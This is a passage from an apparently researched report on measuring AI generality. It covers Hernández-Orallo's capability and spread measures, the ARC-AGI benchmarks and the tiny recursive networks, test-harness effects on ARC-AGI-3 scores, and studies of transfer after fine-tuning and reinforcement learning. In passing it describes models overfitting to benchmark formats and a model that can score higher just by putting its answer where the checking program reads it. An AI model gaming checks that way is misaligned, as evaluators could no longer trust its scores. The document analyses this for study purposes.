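| Recognising distorted images | People, macaques, six neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
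| Remembering smells | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Physical puzzles | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Atari games, difficulty from score rankings | 23 AI systems, one human reference | 0.83 | −0.17 |

The letter series show most clearly what a specialised program looks like. They come from the C-test, an intelligence test described in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014). An easy series is a, d, g, j, which continues with m and has a difficulty of 9. A harder one is c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, which continues with d and has a difficulty of 14. The test's makers calculated difficulty by adding the length of a program that generates the series to the logarithm of its running time, using the program with the lowest total. The difficulty therefore doesn't depend on how well anyone does on the test.

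Two of the programs looked for regular steps through the alphabet and reached capabilities between 11 and 12. They solved some difficult series built from such steps, but failed on simple series that followed other patterns. Most of the people were more general than these programs. People's mean normalised generality was 0.45, and more capable people tended to be more general (correlation 0.36).

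On the image test, people had the highest capability and generality. Humans and macaques always had success rates above 0.6 on the least distorted images, while none of the neural networks did. But Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that the images covered a narrow range of difficulty, and that the set-up itself may have produced the correlation of 0.92. On another benchmark, simple learning programs were more general than people of similar capability. All the AI systems date from 2021 or earlier, so we can infer little about current language models from these comparisons.

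The rats' results are harder to interpret. In each trial, a rat had to pick out a new smell from up to about 70 it had met before. Researchers often score this task by counting how many correct answers a rat gives before its first mistake, which assumes that its memory works until it is full and then fails. Most of the rats had nearly flat curves instead. They may have found some smells easier than others, or made mistakes at random. The number of smells may also be a poor measure of how hard the task is for a rat.

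### Individual generality and the general factor

The psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and attributed this to a general factor, g. The strength of g describes a group of people taking a set of tests. Psychologists can also estimate a g score for one person, but as Hernández-Orallo points out, two people with the same g score may differ in how evenly they perform across the tests.

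If everyone in a group is perfectly general, their results on any two tests tend to agree, because the more capable people solve everything the less capable ones solve. Hernández-Orallo calculates that if capabilities and difficulties follow the same bell curve, results on single problems correlate at about 0.47 on average. Scores on tests made of randomly grouped problems can correlate at more than 0.99.

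However, a strong general factor does not show that the individuals are general. For example, four agents might solve 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the problems at every level of difficulty. If a tester randomly divides a large number of problems into several tests, the agents will finish in the same order on each, and a single factor will explain the results, even though all four have flat curves like B's. The correlations also depend on how the tester groups the problems. If the only agents tested are B and a mirror image of B that solves only geometry, the algebra and geometry scores are perfectly negatively correlated, but two tests that each mix the subjects equally show no difference between the agents.

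In the maze results, some individuals were very general even though no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variation between the 496 people. About 13% had negative normalised generality, which means they did worse on the easier mazes. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that these people may have used strategies that suit only certain mazes, such as staying near the middle. With only 23 mazes each, some may have made careless mistakes.

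A factor also depends on which agents are in the group, which is a particular problem for AI because anyone can copy a program. If a tester added many copies of an agent that solves only one kind of hard problem, the factor could change so much that the ordinary agents looked unusual. Each ordinary agent's spread would stay the same, provided the difficulties came from the problems themselves.

Spearman also reported that g matters less among more able people. In one analysis, the average correlation between test scores was 0.78 in a group with low ability but only 0.47 in a group with normal ability. He called this the law of diminishing returns, after the idea in economics. Later researchers found the same pattern many times.

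Critics suspect that a ceiling effect lowers the correlations between tests in abler groups, because tests that are too easy for a group leave little variation to share. In a 1995 experiment, Fogarty and Stankov gave the abler group harder problems and the other group easier ones, and the abler group had the higher correlations.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues restated Spearman's law as a claim about individuals, that more capable agents are less general. Only three of the 13 correlations they report are negative, and the strongest of those, −0.32, becomes +0.11 under another measure of difficulty. This is evidence against the restated law, but it doesn't refute Spearman's original claim, which concerns correlations between tests within a group.

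### How the choice of problems changes the result

The 2021 measure can make a specialised system look general if difficulty is rated by subject, just as the even-number calculator would look general if odd factors counted as hard. Suppose the tester rates all the algebra as easier than all the geometry, with algebra at difficulties 0 to 5 and geometry at 5 to 10. B solves all the algebra and none of the geometry, so its spread is zero and it looks perfectly general. A solves the easier half of each subject, from 0 to 2.5 and from 5 to 7.5, so it looks less general, with a spread of about 3.5.

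Difficulty estimates based on AI systems' results can be misleading. Tennis ranked as the most difficult Atari game, but weaker systems tended to do better on it than stronger ones. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo suggest that a simple player can avoid heavy losses by never serving.

Measuring difficulty from the problems themselves avoids depending on other systems, but researchers still have to choose a measure. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried two on a classic data set of 150 iris flowers, which 419 programs had sorted into three species. The first was the share of a flower's ten closest matches that belong to another species. The second was the number of steps a decision tree needs to classify the flower.

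Changing the measure raised mean normalised generality from 0.75 to 0.84 and reversed the sign of the −0.32 correlation. The most capable program changed from a neural network to a linear discriminant, and the most general changed from a kind of decision tree to a support vector machine.

Even if everyone agrees on the order of the problems, the distances between their difficulties affect measured capability. Replacing each difficulty h with h²/10 keeps the problems in the same order and the range from 0 to 10. But A's capability falls to 2.5, B's stays at 5 and C's rises to 7.5, although the agents have solved the same problems. Capability is easiest to interpret when a unit means the same thing throughout the scale, such as one more smell to remember. In the 2014 note, Hernández-Orallo treats the importance of easy and hard tasks as a choice that depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

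The mix of subjects also affects the measures. If algebra makes up 80% of the problems at every level instead of 50%, B's capability rises from 5 to 8 and its spread falls from 5 to 4. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo warn against filling a benchmark with small variations of one problem, because systems can specialise in the resulting cluster.

Normalised generality also changes with the range of the test. Suppose the original test, with equal amounts of algebra and geometry, continues up to difficulty 20, and B solves nothing harder than 10. B's capability and spread are both still 5, but its normalised generality rises from 0 to 0.82, almost the same as the mean for the Atari systems. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommend including problems that every agent solves and problems that none can solve, to avoid ceiling effects. That is good advice for measuring capability and spread,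 but following it can give a specialist a high normalised score. Normalised figures from tests with different ranges are therefore hard to compare.

A single failure on an easy problem can greatly increase the spread of a very capable agent. In the 2018 report, Hernández-Orallo analyses the 2005 World Computer Chess Championship, using each opponent's final score as its difficulty. The winner, Zappa, won every match except a draw with the program that came last. Because of that draw, Zappa's generality was only 0.28, the third lowest of the 12 programs. The penalty is useful if a strong system is unreliable on easy tasks, but one draw is too little evidence that Zappa was.

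## What do the ARC-AGI puzzle tests show about specialised systems?

ARC-AGI is a series of three puzzle benchmarks that test whether a system can work out a rule it has not seen before. In 2025, two very small neural networks beat several well-known language models on these puzzles. Other researchers then analysed the networks and found that neither could solve a puzzle without first training on that puzzle's own examples.

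### The three versions

François Chollet released the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019 with the paper that defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. ARC Prize, an organisation he co-founded, now runs the tests.

Each puzzle in versions 1 and 2 usually shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be to fill hollow shapes with red. Every cell of the answer must be right, though most published scores allow two attempts. Version 2, from 2025, has harder puzzles, but people with no prior training can still solve each one.

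ARC Prize publishes many of the puzzles so that developers can train and test their systems. It keeps others off the internet and uses them to check claimed scores. It calls these semi-private because testing a company's model requires sending the puzzles to that company.

Version 3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 games that come without instructions, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Players have to experiment to find out what the goal is and how to reach it. People with no prior knowledge solved all 135.

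The score on version 3 depends on how many actions a system takes. A system earns (h/a)² on each level, up to a maximum of 1, where h is the number of actions a reference player needed and a is the number the system used. A system that takes 100 actions where the reference player took 10 gets 1% for that level. At launch the reference player was the second-best of ten first-time players, so ordinary players lose marks too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, the score someone would get by taking 44% more actions than the reference player on every level. A score of 48% on version 3 therefore doesn't mean a system solved 48% of the games, and it can't be compared with 48% on the earlier versions.

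### Two very small networks

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, June 2025) describes a network with 27 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, compared with billions in large language models. Its brain-inspired design has a slow part for planning and a fast part for details. The network drafts an answer, feeds the draft back into itself and revises it several times. It learned from about 1,000 examples, with no earlier training on text.

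Wang and colleagues reported that their network scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting and 21.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7. They also reported nearly perfect results on very hard Sudoku puzzles and large mazes, where language models scored zero, and presented the network as an advance towards "general-purpose reasoning systems".

Four months later, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reduced the design to the Tiny Recursive Model, a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. The model reportedly scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, higher than DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Jolicoeur-Martineau describes as more than 10,000 times larger.

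Each of these names refers to several trained networks. The Tiny Recursive Model, for example, scored 87% on hard Sudoku with a network of 5 million parameters, but its ARC-AGI scores come from a different network with 7 million. A language model such as o3-mini can attempt a grid puzzle, a Sudoku and a question about tax law with the same parameters.

*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports ARC Prize's test of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on its semi-private puzzles. The model scored 32% on 100 puzzles from version 1 and 2% on 120 from version 2. ARC Prize called the 32% impressive for such a small model, but did not regard the 2% as meaningful progress. It had expected some drop from the public score because nobody had matched the public and semi-private puzzles of version 1 for difficulty. A model that was merely overfitted to the public puzzles might have scored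 10% or less. Still, 32% is slightly below the 34.5% that Wang and colleagues quoted for o3-mini, so the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's lead over o3-mini may not hold on hidden puzzles.

Two other groups have tested the Tiny Recursive Model. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trained copy ARC Prize had released for verification scored 40% on the 400 public evaluation puzzles of version 1. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a copy retrained for the study scored 44.6% on version 1, close to the published score, but only 2.5% on version 2, or three puzzles out of 120.

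### Where the scores came from

ARC Prize also ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to measure its contribution. The brain-inspired hierarchy contributed little. When ARC Prize replaced it with an ordinary transformer (the design behind most language models) of the same size, the score fell by about five points at most, even though nobody had tuned the transformer for the task. Shakhvalieva and colleagues later compared separate slow and fast parts with a single shared part and found that neither was consistently better.

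Revising the draft answer, which ARC Prize calls the outer loop, mattered much more. One revision added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from revising during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes beat one trained with a single pass by more than 15 points, even when each had only one pass at test time. Roye-Azar and colleagues found something similar in the Tiny Recursive Model, which reached 38.25% after its first step and gained only about two points from the remaining steps.

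Shakhvalieva and colleagues found that repetition mattered less on these puzzles. In their tests, a network without repeated steps scored 33.5% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 40.3% for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. On hard Sudoku, they scored 18.3% and 50% respectively. Repetition seems to help most with puzzles that need a long search, and its value on ARC-AGI may depend on other details of the training.

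Both small networks also rely on augmentation, which means making altered copies of each puzzle by rotating, reflecting or recolouring it. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 copies per puzzle. ARC Prize found that 300 worked nearly as well and that 30 came within 4% of the best result.

The network also uses altered copies at test time. It answers many copies of the same puzzle, a program reverses the alterations in those answers, and the most common result becomes the final answer. ARC Prize found that this voting had a limited effect on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. The effect on the Tiny Recursive Model was large. Roye-Azar and colleagues found that it scored 29.25% when it answered each puzzle once and 40% when it voted over 1,000 copies, a difference of 43 of the 400 puzzles.

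The ablation most relevant to specialisation changed the training data. Wang and colleagues had trained their network on the examples from 960 puzzles: the 400 evaluation puzzles on which they would later test it, and 560 from the public training set and a related collection called ConceptARC. ARC Prize removed the 560 and trained the network only on the evaluation puzzles' examples. It still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full training set.

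So practice on other puzzles added about ten points, and most of the score came from training on the test puzzles themselves. Some of the remaining 31% may also reflect transfer, since learning from one evaluation puzzle could have helped the network with another. ARC Prize guessed that a network trained on one puzzle at a time would score about 21%, but did not have time to try it.

### A new puzzle needs new training

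The networks depend on this training because they don't receive a puzzle's examples at test time. A program splits each puzzle into single pairs of grids and labels each pair with an identifier, a code for the puzzle and any rotation or recolouring applied to it. During training, the network learns to produce the second grid of a pair from the first grid and the identifier. At test time it gets only a new grid and the puzzle's identifier, so anything it can use about the puzzle's rule must already be in its parameters, linked to that identifier. ARC Prize concludes that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model works only on puzzles whose identifiers were in its training data.

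Roye-Azar and colleagues tested this dependence in the Tiny Recursive Model. They left the grids and the voting unchanged but replaced each identifier with a blank one or with one chosen at random. Accuracy fell from 40% to zero in both cases.

The zero is less surprising than it sounds, because nobody could reliably solve one of these puzzles from the test grid alone. Many different rules could apply to the same grid. But a person can start on a new puzzle by looking at its examples, whereas this network can use them only through training.

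Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the identifier works like a key in a lookup table, with a separate procedure stored for each puzzle. They present this as a hypothesis because they did not examine the network's internal workings, and they tested only one trained copy on one benchmark. They also write that the evaluation identifiers do not overlap with the training identifiers. This is hard to reconcile with ARC Prize's account, in which the training data includes the evaluation puzzles' examples. A network could hardly learn what an identifier stands for without training on it.

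This design is strong evidence that the trained networks are specialised. If someone wrote 400 new puzzles as difficult as the old ones, a network that had solved 40% of the old puzzles would have no identifiers for the new ones, so it couldn't solve them until it was trained again.

Retraining the model also takes a lot of computation. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that the original training procedure took more than 48 hours on four high-end processors, well over the computing limit of ARC Prize's 2025 competition. The paper therefore looks for a way to adapt the model to new puzzles with less computation.

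### Low scores on ARC-AGI-2

The fall from 32% on version 1 to 2% on version 2 is much weaker evidence of specialisation. Version 2 is harder, so a general system with limited capability would also score lower on it. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on version 2 in May 2025, and Jolicoeur-Martineau gives 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both are language models that can write programs and answer questions on a huge range of subjects, so a score of 2% doesn't prove that the small network is specialised.

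Small networks have improved since then, but mostly on version 1. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes a revised Tiny Recursive Model, and Shakhvalieva and colleagues built their own network with 13.6 million parameters.

| Network | Tested by | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | Its developers | 40.3% | 5% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | ARC Prize, semi-private puzzles | 32% | 2% |
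| Tiny Recursive Model | Its developer | 45% | 8% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Shakhvalieva and colleagues | 44.6% | 2.5% |
| Revised Tiny Recursive Model | Its developers | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues' network | Its developers | 59.5% | 11.7% |

The highest version 2 score belongs to another relative, the Universal Reasoning Model. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* cites 16.0% for it, but Shakhvalieva and colleagues got only 7.5% when they retrained a smaller configuration. The scores evidently depend considerably on the training setup, but they do suggest that this family of networks is less capable on harder puzzles.

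### The case for training on the examples

ARC Prize does not regard training on the evaluation puzzles as a leak. Every solver gets the examples, and the network never trains on the answer to the test grid. The network learns the rule by adjusting its parameters until it can reproduce the examples, whereas a person would study them. ARC Prize compares this to writing a small program for each puzzle and storing it in the network.

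A system called CompressARC strengthens the defence. For each puzzle, it starts with a network of 76,000 random parameters and trains it only on that puzzle's examples, which takes about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card. ARC Prize (2025) reports that CompressARC solved 20% of the version 1 evaluation puzzles. It can't have memorised anything from other puzzles, because it never saw any. That looks a lot like the efficient learning Chollet wanted to measure, even if its designers supplied some of the knowledge by choosing the form of the network.

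ARC Prize rewards specialised methods. In its 2025 paper awards, the Tiny Recursive Model won first place and CompressARC won third. The winning entries in its 2024 and 2025 competitions also adapted their models to the puzzles at test time.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as the system. A trained network needs its training program to attempt a new puzzle, and the puzzle must consist of coloured grids of a size the system can handle. Researchers can also retrain the same design for Sudoku or mazes, so the method is broader than any one network it produces. Training on the examples is a legitimate way to solve ARC-AGI puzzles. A good score achieved that way is evidence that the system can learn grid puzzles, but it is poor evidence for Wang and colleagues' larger claim about general-purpose reasoning.

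### General-purpose models on the same puzzles

A language model reads the examples and the test grid as text, then writes an answer without any change to its parameters, so it can attempt a new puzzle straight away. In late 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports 90.4% for a later model in the same series, Claude Opus 5.

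These models may still owe part of their success to familiarity with the format. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Those are the correct ARC colours for the numbers, but the test supplied only numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. ARC Prize infers that the model's training data contained plenty of ARC material. It also believes that models now overfit to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 because the public and hidden puzzles are so alike, though it can't tell whether developers intend this or how much it raises the scores.

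Version 3 may have the same problem. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on it, nearly four times the previous record, but Anthropic developed the model after the format became public. The Decoder compares this score with results on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. There, Opus 5 improved far less on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and roughly tied with two other models. It wrote out the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

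Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the same genre of games. Such training would be a less obvious kind of specialisation than a missing identifier. But Witness can't show what data Anthropic used, and comparing individual games gives weak evidence unless the games are equally hard.

### The effect of the test harness

In *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (July 2026), Alberto pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on ARC-AGI versions 1 and 2 but only 7.8% on version 3. Version 3 changes the format, difficulty and scoring all at once, and part of the low score came from the test harness, so the gap doesn't by itself show that the model was specialised in static grids.

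A harness is the program that connects a model to a test. In version 3, it sends the model each new state of the game, passes back the model's moves, and controls how much of the game's history the model receives. OpenAI found that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol still received its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

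OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One preserves the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarises old history instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the model was the same in both runs.

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. Its standard one is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that a model's developer designed for it, which for OpenAI's models means preserved reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September 2026 results on the semi-private games:

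| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra-high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort did. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter than it did at maximum effort with the standard harness. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best standard run. The adapter scores are too close to the ceiling to show much about which effort setting is best.

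Comparisons between models therefore need to use the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement in about two months.

A harness can itself be specialised. When ARC Prize and Duke University tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness built by hand for one game, it scored 97.1% on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet rules out harnesses that people made for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. Preserved reasoning and compaction are acceptable by that standard, so Astra's 99.9% can't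 be dismissed as the work of people who had studied the games.

The gap means that anyone who claims that a model is general has to name the harness as well as the model. With its earlier reasoning preserved, which is close to how OpenAI's customers use its models, Astra can learn nearly all of these games. With the standard harness, it loses many marks on games that it can otherwise finish. Those losses show how much it depends on access to its earlier reasoning, not that the games are too hard for it to work out.

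Which condition is fairer depends on the question. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, since a general system shouldn't need special arrangements. But the human testers, who had no scratch pad, could still remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, and a model can't if the harness deletes its reasoning.

Even the higher score comes from a narrow domain. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. When ARC Prize launched version 3, it said that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, and it does not claim that Astra's score does.

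## Do gains from training carry over to harder problems and other subjects?

The small ARC-AGI networks had to train on each puzzle's own examples. Developers of language models hope that training on some problems will also improve performance on problems unlike them, which researchers call transfer. Researchers have tested for transfer using easier or harder problems of the same kind and problems from other subjects.

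### Two ways to train a model

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains a model on problems with written answers, often full solutions from a stronger model. Training adjusts the parameters of the model being trained so that it becomes more likely to write those answers word for word.

In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model writes its own solutions and a program checks whether each final answer is right. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another:

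advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of 16 attempts are right. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes every word of the right attempts more likely and every word of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, the model learns nothing from that problem.

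Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the solutions supplied, and reinforcement learning rewards anything that gets the training problems right, so neither requires the model to learn a general method. If every training problem involved multiplying two even numbers, a procedure that worked only for even numbers would receive as much reward as ordinary multiplication. A model can also score higher just by learning to put its answer where the checking program reads it. To detect transfer, a tester therefore needs to score the model on problems of another kind or level, both before and after training.

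### Easier and harder problems

Earlier studies disagreed about whether training a model on easy problems also improves it on hard ones. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) suspected that the disagreement came partly from human judgements of difficulty. They used item response theory to rank the items in six benchmarks by difficulty, based on the recorded answers of thousands of language models (5,870 for GSM8K). They then divided each benchmark into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest. For each group, they fine-tuned seven models on that group alone and tested them on the other nine.

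Training helped most on questions about as difficult as the ones used for training. The gain shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes became a loss. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, a model trained on the easiest tenth of questions did well on neighbouring groups but much worse on the harder half. On BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, models trained on the hardest tenth did worse on easy questions than they had before training. There were exceptions, such as on GSM8K, where Alibaba's Qwen models improved moderately across difficulty levels, while Meta's Llama models mostly did not.

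These results show that gains don't always carry over between difficulty levels, but they may understate how much transfer is possible. The training sets were small, since a tenth of GSM8K is only about 130 problems. The ranking may also mix difficulty with subject. If the hardest tenth of BBH is mostly one kind of task, a model trained on it is tested on new kinds of task as well as new difficulty levels in the other groups.

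The problems that are hard for models also differ from those people would expect. The correlation between a problem's estimated difficulty and the number of reasoning steps in its solution was 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH, a collection of competition problems. A study that defines easy problems as those with short solutions therefore tests a different kind of transfer from one that uses difficulty for models, which may be why the earlier results conflict.

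### Training on the test itself

Developers usually keep test items separate from training items, so that a good score can't come from memory. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, asked how much this separation matters. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training items and another on its test items, and gave both copies the test. The Oracle Performance Gap is the difference between the two scores as a share of the second copy's score:

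gap = (score after training on the test items − score after training on the training items) / score after training on the test items

With reinforcement learning, the gap almost disappeared. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters scored 68.8% on MATH before further training, 74.8% after training on the training items and 74.4% after training on the test items, a gap of −0.5%. On HeadQA, which uses Spanish medical exams, the gap was 0.7%. Fine-tuning on worked solutions left a gap of 35% on MATH, but both fine-tuned models scored below the original, with 42.0% after fine-tuning on the training items and 64.2% after fine-tuning on the test items.

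A small gap shows that the gain extends to new items of the same kind, which memorisation alone would not achieve. Chen and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that new items from the same source no longer measure generalisation. The small gap is also less surprising than it looks, because in reinforcement learning the model learns only whether its answer was right, which makes it a slow way to memorise a test. The gap does not show whether the gain extends to other kinds of problem, which the study examines in three further tests.

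For difficulty, a language model sorted MATH problems into five levels, and Chen and colleagues trained a separate copy on each level. Three rows of the results for the larger model are enough to see the pattern:

| Further training | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 5 (hardest) | Average of all five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 52.0% | 77.6% |
| Level 1 only | 97.0% | 52.0% | 78.6% |
| Level 5 only | 94.5% | 64.0% | 80.1% |

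They report that hard training transfers to easy problems but not the reverse, but a comparison with the untrained model doesn't support this. The copy trained on level 5 scored 94.5% on level 1, slightly below the untrained model's 95.5%. The copy trained on level 1 scored 52.0% on level 5, the same as the untrained model. Across the four levels that each copy had not trained on, the level 5 copy gained 0.75 points over the untrained model and the level 1 copy gained 1.5. (For a smaller model, the gains were 2.1 and 1.0.) The level 5 copy's 12-point gain on level 5 was also measured on the same problems it had trained on.

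Chen and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 mathematics problems with very similar wording and topics, then tested it on five sets of 80 problems that were progressively less similar to the training problems. The model gained 17.5 points on the most similar set, gained almost nothing on the next two, and lost 1.25 and 2.5 points on the last two. This is convincing evidence that the gain disappeared, but not that narrow training did harm, because 2.5 points is two problems out of 80.

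Finally, they rewrote problems to include a false rule, such as doing addition before multiplication, so that 2 + 3 × 4 equals 20. Scores fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the larger trained model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller one. The trained models evidently often fall back on the usual rule. But the study gives no scores for the untrained models on these problems, so the training may not have caused this.

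### From derivation to guessing

In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) used invented equations, which let them control how the test differed from the training and see which method the model used. Each problem gives the model an output and a short program that turns one string of digits into another. The model has to find inputs that produce that output.

One of these programs replaces each digit with its difference from the next digit, and the last digit with its difference from the first. If the output is 1212, a solver can start by choosing 5 as the first digit. The second must then be 4 or 6. Choosing 6 makes the third 4 or 8, and choosing 8 makes the fourth 7 or 9. The fourth must also differ from the first by 2, so it is 7, and the answer is 5687. Pang and Wang call this derivation. The alternative is enumeration, guessing whole strings and checking each one, which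 takes up to 10,000 attempts.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 18 such programs, with outputs of four to six digits and two answers required. The resulting model, Mono, scored about 90% on six programs it had never seen. When they asked for three to six answers instead of two, it still scored above 80%. It scored 6% on another set of programs, whose output is one digit longer or shorter than the input.

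Mono's method changed along with its score. It used derivation on 85% of problems of the familiar kind but on 48% of those where the length changes. In most failures, it tried one string after another until it ran out of space. A language model classified the responses and agreed with human labels on 96 of 100. Before Mono had written any reasoning, a simple classifier could predict from its internal state, with better than chance accuracy, which method it would use, so Mono may pick a method before it has analysed the program.

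To fix this, Pang and Wang trained a second model, Mixed, on equal numbers of the original problems and problems with exactly one solution. For example, if a program reverses the digits and adds 1 to each, a solver can find the input that produces 4321 by subtracting 1 from each digit and reversing the result, which gives 0123. Guessing almost never finds the one right string, so the model earns almost all its reward through derivation. Mixed scored about the same as Mono on the familiar problems. Over three training runs, it averaged 21.7% on the problems with a change of length, against 5.3% for Mono, and used derivation on 93% of them.

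A possible explanation comes from information theory. If N strings are possible and K are correct, a solver needs log₂(N/K) bits of information to find a correct one. For one correct string among 10,000, that is 13.3 bits. Working out one digit supplies 3.3 bits, while rejecting one wrong string supplies about 0.00014 bits. Pang and Wang prove that the credit reinforcement learning gives a step equals, on average, the increase in the chance of a correct answer due to that step. A step that raises the chance from 10% to 40% therefore gets an average credit of 0.3. Derivation has more steps that raise the chance of a correct answer, and this difference is easier to detect in training when problems have a single solution. As the theory predicts, a tighter limit on response length also led to more derivation.

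The choice of method explains only part of the results. Mono used derivation on almost half of the problems with a change of length but scored only 6%, and Mixed used it on nearly all of them but lost more than three-quarters of the marks. When Pang and Wang raised the share of single-solution problems to three-quarters, the model used derivation even more often but made more calculation errors and was less accurate overall than Mixed.

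The 6% also doesn't cleanly separate specialisation from limited capability. The programs that change the length also use different arithmetic, and the paper's sample problem has a nine-digit output and asks for three answers, so at least some of these problems are also harder in the ordinary sense. The comparison with Mixed is more informative. Both models started from the same parameters, so the comparison shows that Mono's training left it worse at these problems than it needed to be.

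Pang and Wang also gave both models ordinary mathematics problems, which neither had practised in this training. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH, and the other benchmarks are harder:

| Benchmark | Before training | Mono | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 76.0% | 77.2% | 75.8% |
| Minerva-Math | 36.0% | 34.9% | 37.5% |
| AMC 2023 | 47.5% | 55.0% | 62.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 37.6% | 38.1% | 39.9% |
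| AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% |

Someone who looked only at MATH-500 would choose Mono, although Mixed leads on all five of the harder benchmarks. Most of the gaps are small, such as seven problems on MATH-500 and three out of 30 on AIME 2025, but Mixed's lead is consistent across the harder benchmarks. The models' written solutions suggest a reason. Mono was more reliable at long calculations such as polynomial division, which MATH-500 often requires, while Mixed kept better track of a problem's structure. For example, one AIME problem reduces to finding every whole number b above 9 for which b + 7 divides 56. Mixed listed all the divisors of 56 and found both 21 and 49. Mono rearranged the equation, checked only the divisors of 7 and missed 21.

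### The transferability index

To compare transfer between subjects, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, divide a model's gain elsewhere by its gain in mathematics. For each benchmark they take the change in score as a fraction of the starting score, and then average these fractions within a group of benchmarks:

transferability index = 100 × (average relative gain in the other group) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

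An index of 100 means that the other group improved as much as mathematics did, in relative terms, and a negative index means that it got worse. In their main experiment, they trained Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics. One copy learned by reinforcement learning and another by fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions. The scores of the first copy on mathematics and on tasks that need little reasoning were:

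| Group | Benchmark | Before | After | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | 328% |
| Mathematics | AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 38.0 | 309% |
| Mathematics | MATH-500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 45% |
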